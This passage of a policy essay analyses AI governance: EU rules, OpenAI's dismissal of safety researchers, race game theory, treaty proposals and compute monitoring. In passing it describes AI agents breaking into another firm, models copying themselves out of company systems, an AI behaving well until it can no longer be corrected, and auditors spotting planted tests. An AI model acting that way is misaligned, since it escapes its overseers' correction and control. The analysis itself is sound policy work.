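Some of these arrangements already have legal force in Europe. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did that month, but must then show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

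Loss of control is one of four risks that a company following the Code must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has to test its model, describe how things could go wrong, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. If a model copies itself out of the company's systems, the company has five days to make a first report. The Code also tells companies not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about these risks to the authorities.

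The company still defines what counts as an acceptable level of risk, although the AI Office can challenge its definition. The Commission can impose fines and order a model off the European market, but the Act gives it no clear power to stop a training run in California. The duty is useful because it makes a company write down why it thinks it will stay in control, so others can find flaws in its reasoning. Amodei's outline would allow a government to do much more.

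### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI tested how well a company can correct itself. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides explain the firings very differently, as Chan reports.

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details of what they had done.

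The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni was working across companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

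Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect information about how its agents broke into another firm, since attackers could use it. But a real breach of the rules can also be a pretext for removing someone inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, because OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and announced the verdict without publishing the evidence. The researchers might be wrong, but nobody independent of OpenAI has had to decide whether they are.

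Other parts of the system did work. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August. A week before news of the dismissals, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of leading researchers openly challenging executives, whom the companies could hardly do without. The dismissals showed the limits of that influence, though they didn't end dissent. In late November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) drew on conversations with more than two dozen sources about unease at the top laboratories. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Concerns that reach the public through unnamed sources are harder to check and harder for a company to act on than those in a signed memo.

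Existing law would cover only part of a dispute over what laboratory staff may disclose. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to deal with it. It doesn't expressly protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. A law that placed evaluators inside every laboratory would also have to define what staff may tell them and who rules on a company's claim that someone has said too much.

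### When one error is final

Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't be the approach to risks that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. If each of 100 trials carries a 1% chance of an irreversible error, the chance of getting through all of them without one is about 37%.

Harari acknowledges this problem in *Nexus*. He treats imperialism, totalitarianism and the world wars partly as failed experiments in how to run an industrial society, and asks how much harm it would do to learn about AI in the same way.

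One reply is that institutions can catch errors before they become final. If they stopped nine in ten of the fatal ones, the risk per trial would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and humanity would survive 100 trials about 90% of the time. But if AI also made it possible to run ten times as many trials, the chance of survival would drop back to 37%. Correction has to improve at least as fast as the number of dangerous experiments grows, which is a reason to limit the experiments as well.

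The other reply is that smaller errors often precede large ones. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed a company and led to an investigation. A regulator that treats each such incident as a warning can learn without a catastrophe, though it may still learn late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators let other 737 MAX aircraft keep flying and grounded them only after a second crash the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

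The systems people fear most are also less likely to give small warnings. An AI that wanted to avoid correction, and understood its situation, would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Self-correction is therefore better suited to preventing passive loss of control, where mistakes build up over years, than sudden, active loss of control.

### Slow institutions and fast machines

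In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is fair, because the length of the tasks that AI can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, task length would grow roughly a hundredfold in the two years between American congressional elections.

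In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into political intransigence in Washington. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but any law would still need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

But a legislature doesn't have to keep up with every model. It can authorize an agency to act under conditions set in advance, as stock exchanges do with automatic pauses in trading. Amodei's waiting period goes further and slows the machines to give people time. Parekh also notes that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could make stricter. Several states trying different rules would resemble Popper's small experiments, since each state could see which rules failed elsewhere.

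This works only if the agency can tell when its conditions are met. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training program counts as AI improving itself, and whether it counts if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and generally prefers to apply existing laws, doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without a clear definition. A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty because it covers all use of a new model to make later ones more capable. But someone must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and companies will have a reason to release improvements in steps just small enough not to count.

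### Correctors that depend on AI

Institutions may be able to keep up only by using AI to check AI. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against other, carelessly built AI. If two checkers each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of one model, they may miss the same one in ten, in which case the second adds nothing. A regulator would therefore want checkers from different developers, although models trained on similar text with similar methods may still miss the same faults.

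An institution can measure how much its checkers miss. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. An agency could plant faults in the material it gives an AI auditor and count how many the auditor reports. This works for faults that people already know how to make. It reveals little about how well the auditor would find faults nobody has imagined, and a capable auditor might recognise which faults were planted.

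The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think the damage is more serious, because AI wears away the institutions that are supposed to do the correcting. They use "institutions" to mean shared norms, such as journalism's commitment to telling the truth, rather than organisations such as a particular newspaper. A newspaper upholds that norm when it prints its corrections. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens such norms in three ways. People who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill. Automated decisions remove the moments when people stop, reflect and disagree. Staff who consult a machine also spend less time with one another, so they lose the shared purpose that makes them willing to argue in good faith. They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", even when people use them as designed.

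Suppose a judge lets AI draft her rulings. When she wrote them herself, she sometimes found that her argument didn't work. If she only reads and signs a fluent draft, the court loses that check even though its rules haven't changed. The software company that doubled its output is a milder case. Its human reviewers kept approving code but commented less often.

The conclusion is too sweeping, though. A court could use AI to search thousands of closed cases for convictions that relied on a discredited forensic method, and leave judges to rehear them. It would find more errors, and judges would still make the decisions. The damage therefore seems to depend largely on which tasks an institution hands over. It is most at risk when it automates the stage where its own people would have noticed a mistake. The legal site Jotwell's review of the article also describes public trust in institutions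 as falling year after year, which suggests that other forces are at work.

### Vagueness and trust in experts

Some reviewers of *Nexus* found its remedies vague, and others thought Harari trusted experts too much. The first complaint is largely right. "Living institutions" could describe a well-run food safety agency or a secret police force. Harari doesn't settle who would appoint the talented staff, what they could order a company to do, or who could overrule them. Amodei's outline answers more of these questions, so the idea can be made precise, though that also gives critics more to object to.

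The complaint about experts is harder to answer. Very few people understand frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies or used to. Lorica asks who would set the criteria for a safe model and who would decide whether a model met them. Harari could reply that self-correction exists because experts make mistakes, as Shechtman's critics did. That reply works only if outsiders can see the experts' reasoning and remove experts from their positions. According to Parekh, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials can't block models by arbitrary or secret decisions. A company could then challenge a refusal. Members of the public would also need a way to challenge approvals they thought too lenient, and companies have less reason to ask for that.

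### Capture and state control

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that govern it and uses them for its own benefit. In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of this when it calls for regulation. The same month David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the biggest companies. He suggested that a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

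Regulatory capture is a real danger. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one, and requiring a licence to train could keep a challenger out just as it was catching up. Some details of Amodei's November plan suggest that it isn't an attempt at capture. Companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask for a weak national law that overrides stricter local ones, and for protection from lawsuits. Parekh reports that Amodei opposes such a national law and says that complying with the law shouldn't shield companies from liability. A waiting period would also restrain the leading companies most, because they are the ones with significantly better models.

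The motive behind a rule, whether suspicious or sincere, doesn't show whether the rule is good. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) sensibly argues that the country needs regulation but shouldn't let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. For example, Congress could adopt embedded evaluators and have an agency choose and pay them, so that they don't depend on the companies for work.

Economic liberals worry more about the state controlling AI than about companies controlling the state. In 2023 Harari wrote that AI needed an equivalent of the US agency that approves new medicines. Pierre Lemieux replied on Econlib that the proposal rests on a "tragic illusion". He expects governments to use robots against disobedient citizens, and thinks the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments can all share AI freely.

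He has plenty of historical evidence, and Harari shares much of his fear, since two of the four principles limit what a government may learn about its citizens. But the power to stop something is different from the power to use it. The medicines agency can keep a drug off the market but cannot make anybody take it. A government could likewise have the authority to halt a training run without having any right to the model. The danger is that the same officials might both test dangerous models and buy them for the police. Sharing models freely also has a drawback, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

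### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts disagree too deeply about AI's future for governments to bet on one forecast. They recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with whatever goes wrong, and relying less on prevention. Their measures include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and strengthening the free press and other foundations of democracy. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. A flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone.

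Much of this is also in Amodei's outline or Harari's book. People who disagree completely about superintelligence could all support incident reporting now, but they differ on the power to halt training and the waiting period, which are large sacrifices if the danger is small.

For harms that people can survive and learn from, resilience is a better policy than blocking individual AI models. Suppose a criminal uses AI to shut down a country's hospital computers. Hospitals with offline backups and staff who can work on paper will keep treating patients, whichever model the criminal used and whether or not anyone saw the attack coming. A regulator that had blocked one dangerous model would not have stopped the criminal from using a similar model from elsewhere.

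Self-correction offers little protection against an error that leaves nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause such an error, because they expect limits outside the AI system to hold. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance of one has a reason to want governments to be able to halt training, as well as self-correcting institutions. However, a government can halt training only at laboratories within its own borders.

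## International cooperation on superintelligence

If a government halts dangerous training at home, a laboratory abroad may simply do it instead. Harari thinks rivals can avoid this outcome because they have kept common rules before. In *Nexus*, he gives the example of the football World Cup, where Brazil and Croatia want to beat each other but can't play unless they accept the same rules. Both also give up performance-enhancing drugs, because otherwise the result would depend on which team had the better chemists.

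The Cold War supports Harari's case better than football does, because nobody can expel the United States or China from AI research the way football's governing body can expel a team. While the United States and the Soviet Union aimed missiles at each other, they helped to eradicate smallpox together and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

Harari also sees a paradox in how AI developers think about trust. In interviews in 2025, he described asking them why they were moving so fast. They said they would like to slow down but couldn't trust their human competitors. When he asked whether they would be able to trust the superintelligence they were building, they said yes. Harari pointed out that people have thousands of years of experience in building trust with other people, but none with superintelligent machines.

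A developer could reply that it can train and test its own AI system but not a rival's. It might also distrust any superintelligence, including its own, but think that somebody will build one anyway and that its own would be slightly safer. This second reply depends on what the rivals will do, and a simple game shows when it makes sense.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries must each choose between keeping to a shared limit on AI and racing to build superintelligence. If both keep to the limit, each scores 3. If only one races, it wins and scores 4, and the other scores 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2 on average, but the cost and danger of racing take away 1, leaving each with 1.

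A country scores higher by racing, whatever the other country does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American AI companies as caught in one.

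The payoffs in the game change if the winner might lose control of the superintelligence it has built. In this example, loss of control has a payoff of −6 for both countries.

| Outcome | No chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1.2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −0.4 each |

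Racing alone now scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, which is less than the 3 for holding, so a country that expects its rival to hold should hold too. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because −0.4 is better than −1.2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will, which with these numbers means at least 44% sure. The game changes from the earlier one to this one when the chance of losing control passes 10%.

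In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement fails unless something punishes cheating, whereas in an assurance game each side mostly needs good evidence of what the other is doing. If a second racer made everyone so careless that the chance of losing control rose from 20% to more than about 31%, holding back would be better even against a rival already racing. If the winner were certain to lose control, nobody would gain by racing.

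However, the agreement holds only if both governments believe the danger is serious. If one puts the chance of losing control at 20% and the other at 2%, the second still gets an expected value of 3.8 from racing alone, so it races. The first can predict this, so it races too. A single government that thinks the risk is low can therefore ruin the agreement, which is a reason to value scientific assessments that both sides accept.

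The scores are invented, and countries don't decide as single players. Companies do most of the racing, and their investors could gain from it even if the country as a whole did not. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. It also reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

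### Six proposals

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a broad prohibition but gives little detail on how it would work. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists AI researchers, Nobel laureates and former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories. Harari also signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization" and is unnecessary, because controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits more safely. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

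According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement doesn't explain how to carry out a moratorium. Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus motivates people to work out the details. The campaign against landmines gives each side some support. It began in 1992 with a simple demand for a ban, and countries signed a treaty five years later, but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

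A month before the statement, more than 200 prominent people, again including Harari, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting systems copy themselves without permission, and building systems that people can't shut down. One advantage of red lines over a ban on superintelligence is that a government can forbid a specific act without deciding how intelligent the system is. But writing a rule against self-copying is much easier than designing a test that proves a model will never copy itself.

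The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations and restrict research into more efficient training methods. Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor them. Members would punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, could disable a data centre by force.

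Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme in March 2025 that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They expected this threat to deter every state from trying. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

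In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its core request is that the American government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would make it possible to slow down if necessary. The signatories didn't ask for a pause, and The Decoder notes that they disagree among themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Their endorsement doesn't commit either company to slowing down.

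The United Nations has set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss it.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence before there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours, which governments would choose | Left to the agreement | Governments |
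| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | International inspectors | Member states, by force if necessary |
| Threat of sabotage | Any state's attempt to dominate through AI | Each state's spies | Each state, by attacking |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing yet | Tools still to be developed | Unspecified |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | The panel assesses evidence but inspects nobody | Nobody |

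Governments and companies have given the most support to the proposals that ask for the least. Sabotage is a partial exception because it needs no one's support. It could work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects an attack no longer expects to win by racing alone. But each side has to guess how much progress the other will tolerate, and a wrong guess could start a war. A country that feared sabotage would also hide or bury its data centres, which would make every other form of checking harder.

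### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The name therefore doesn't mean that the talks are about systems that far outperform humans.

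CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at that summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

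The warning channel is the most concrete result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert. It isn't clear whether the United States would have had to report the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. A government might be slow to admit, particularly to a rival, that one of its companies had lost control of an AI system.

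Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a human who approves a target in a few seconds would still count as "involved", and outsiders cannot see how an army makes its decisions.

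Competition continued in the week of the summit, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The United Nations process includes far more countries but has less power. In a preliminary report released in July 2026, its 40-member scientific panel warned that by the time evidence of AI's risks is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The General Assembly had approved the panel's members over American objections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that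 such a panel needs independence from governments and enough political support for them to listen. Without American support, the UN panel's findings are less likely to produce the shared belief in danger that an assurance game requires.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined what the delegations said. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the statement from China and a large group of developing countries didn't mention human rights. Delegations offered very little on how to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. Access to the technology was the theme most of them shared.

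The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead talks among governments on which areas of AI governance deserve priority, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will feed into a review in September 2027. The people who called for red lines wanted a working agreement nine months before the review.

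### Counting computing power

Any agreement that limits AI training needs a way for outsiders to detect violations. Software is easy to hide, so most proposals rely on monitoring computing power instead. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide because it needs a large building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity.

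A typical 2023 AI chip can carry out about 10^15 operations a second, but manages perhaps 40% of that during training. At this rate, 29,000 chips would take about 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower, so 290 chips, which would fit in one room, could reach it in the same time. This is why the treaty would also monitor very small groups of chips. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit.

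The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing in chip-hours and label every job with details such as the user, the model and the type of work. Outsiders could then see what share of the computing goes into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one, when most of the chips serve customers instead.

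A company could mislabel its research as customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that basic logs wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that meant 6% of a company's chips, a company with a million could hide 60,000, enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

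A more basic difficulty is that a treaty limit of 10^26 operations, the number American lawmakers have used to identify the most advanced AI models, would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 showing that these models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that.

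The next day, a pseudonymous forum user wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this was "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some plans assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods because only large, monitored data centres could use them. That assumption fails if smaller data centres are enough. Another user replied that Kaplan's claim covers most of the models, so the largest could still have used more than 10^26.

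Any fixed limit will also become less useful over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need 10^24 a little over four years later. The limit would have to fall just as fast to keep the same models out of reach, and would eventually cover ordinary computers that nobody could monitor.

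A company developing a new model cannot easily avoid using a lot of computing in total, because it runs many experiments to work out how to train the model. An inspector who counts the computing used for all of these experiments sees much more than the final training run. This works less well against a company that has copied its methods from others, since it can skip most of the experiments. An agreement might therefore have to keep some methods secret, which would conflict with the openness that inspection needs.

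Governments could instead limit what a model can do, much like the shared limits Altman and Brockman proposed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies base such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. This loss can be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

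Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that the measure does not capture the effects of later reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much better at coding and science.

Whatever is measured, someone outside the company has to see the evidence, and companies have reasons to keep it secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents, with outside evaluators checking the figures. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most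 informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to withhold information that could help other developers. An American or Chinese inspector in the other country's laboratories would face much stronger objections.

### Objections to a common limit

Critics expect countries to cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. It secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, but the treaty had no inspectors. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a country caught cheating early ends up in an open race and scores 1 instead of 4. Cheating then has a lower expected score than complying if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough to deter cheating, but only if it finds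 the violation before the cheating country has won.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, are harder to control by treaty because published copies cannot be recalled. Axios reports that Chinese models of this kind are closing the gap with the best American ones. A limit on new training would still restrict future releases, because developers must train a model before they can release it. It would do much less to stop people from improving models already in circulation, so an agreement becomes less effective the longer it is delayed.

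Enforcement would also give the enforcers a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by two governments would have inspectors wherever there were more than a few AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a more limited model. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries and can't seize anything themselves. But the nuclear treaty they help enforce let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised never to build any, and a treaty on AI could likewise preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

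Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy in return. The Global Dialogue suggests what a similar bargain for AI might look like. Poorer countries want access to the technology, and richer ones could offer it in exchange for inspections and a limit on training.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to single points of failure applies mainly to schemes that ban AI everywhere except in a few licensed projects. A limit that applies equally to all developers avoids much of this problem because it does not reduce the number of developers. The monitoring system could still become a single point of failure. If every country relied on the same software to watch its chips, a hacker who compromised that software could hide a training run anywhere.

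Delaying superintelligence could mean losing enormous benefits. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death the moment it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths that it would have prevented. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. It would cut the risk only if people used the year to make AI safer.

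Supporters of a limit add that much of the benefit of AI doesn't depend on superintelligence. Existing AI can provide some of it, and non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI might provide more. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's potential discoveries these systems could make.

### When companies agree to slow down

Companies could try to slow AI development together without waiting for governments, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agreed to delay their best products, customers could complain that they were paying for worse ones.

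On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

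Companies that agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. The law does generally protect companies that join together to ask the government for new rules. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" therefore face less legal risk than companies would if they privately agreed on a release date.

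Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. An antitrust exemption would be quicker but could give the largest companies a pretext for dividing the market between them. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do. Such guidance would let companies share information about dangerous behaviour in their models without letting them decide together when to release the next one.

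### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control is the precedent most often cited for cooperation on AI, because it worked between countries that deeply distrusted each other. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A 1987 treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors monitored the other.

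Nuclear inspectors could count missiles and follow plutonium through a power station. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better science hasn't changed that figure much, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling. Bombs are also hard to copy, while a thief who steals a trained model has all of it. A country can give up plutonium for weapons without much effect on daily life, but ordinary businesses also depend on the chips that train AI.

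An agreement on superintelligence would also differ from nuclear arms control in its timing, because it would have to come before anybody built a superintelligence. The superpowers limited their weapons only after each had built enough to destroy the other. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Neither would risk going first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

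International cooperation should in one respect be easier on superintelligence than on nuclear weapons. The country that won the race for the bomb didn't have to worry that its bombs would act against it. A government that believed the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it would have a selfish reason to hold back, which no government had in 1946. The difficulty is convincing governments of this risk before they have seen a loss of control happen.

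Nuclear agreements also don't last by themselves. The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way talks and discussed nuclear arms. The meeting could be a turning point or a forgotten photo opportunity, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

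The warning channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. They banned most nuclear tests that summer, but took another nine years to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles. Hardin writes that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years.
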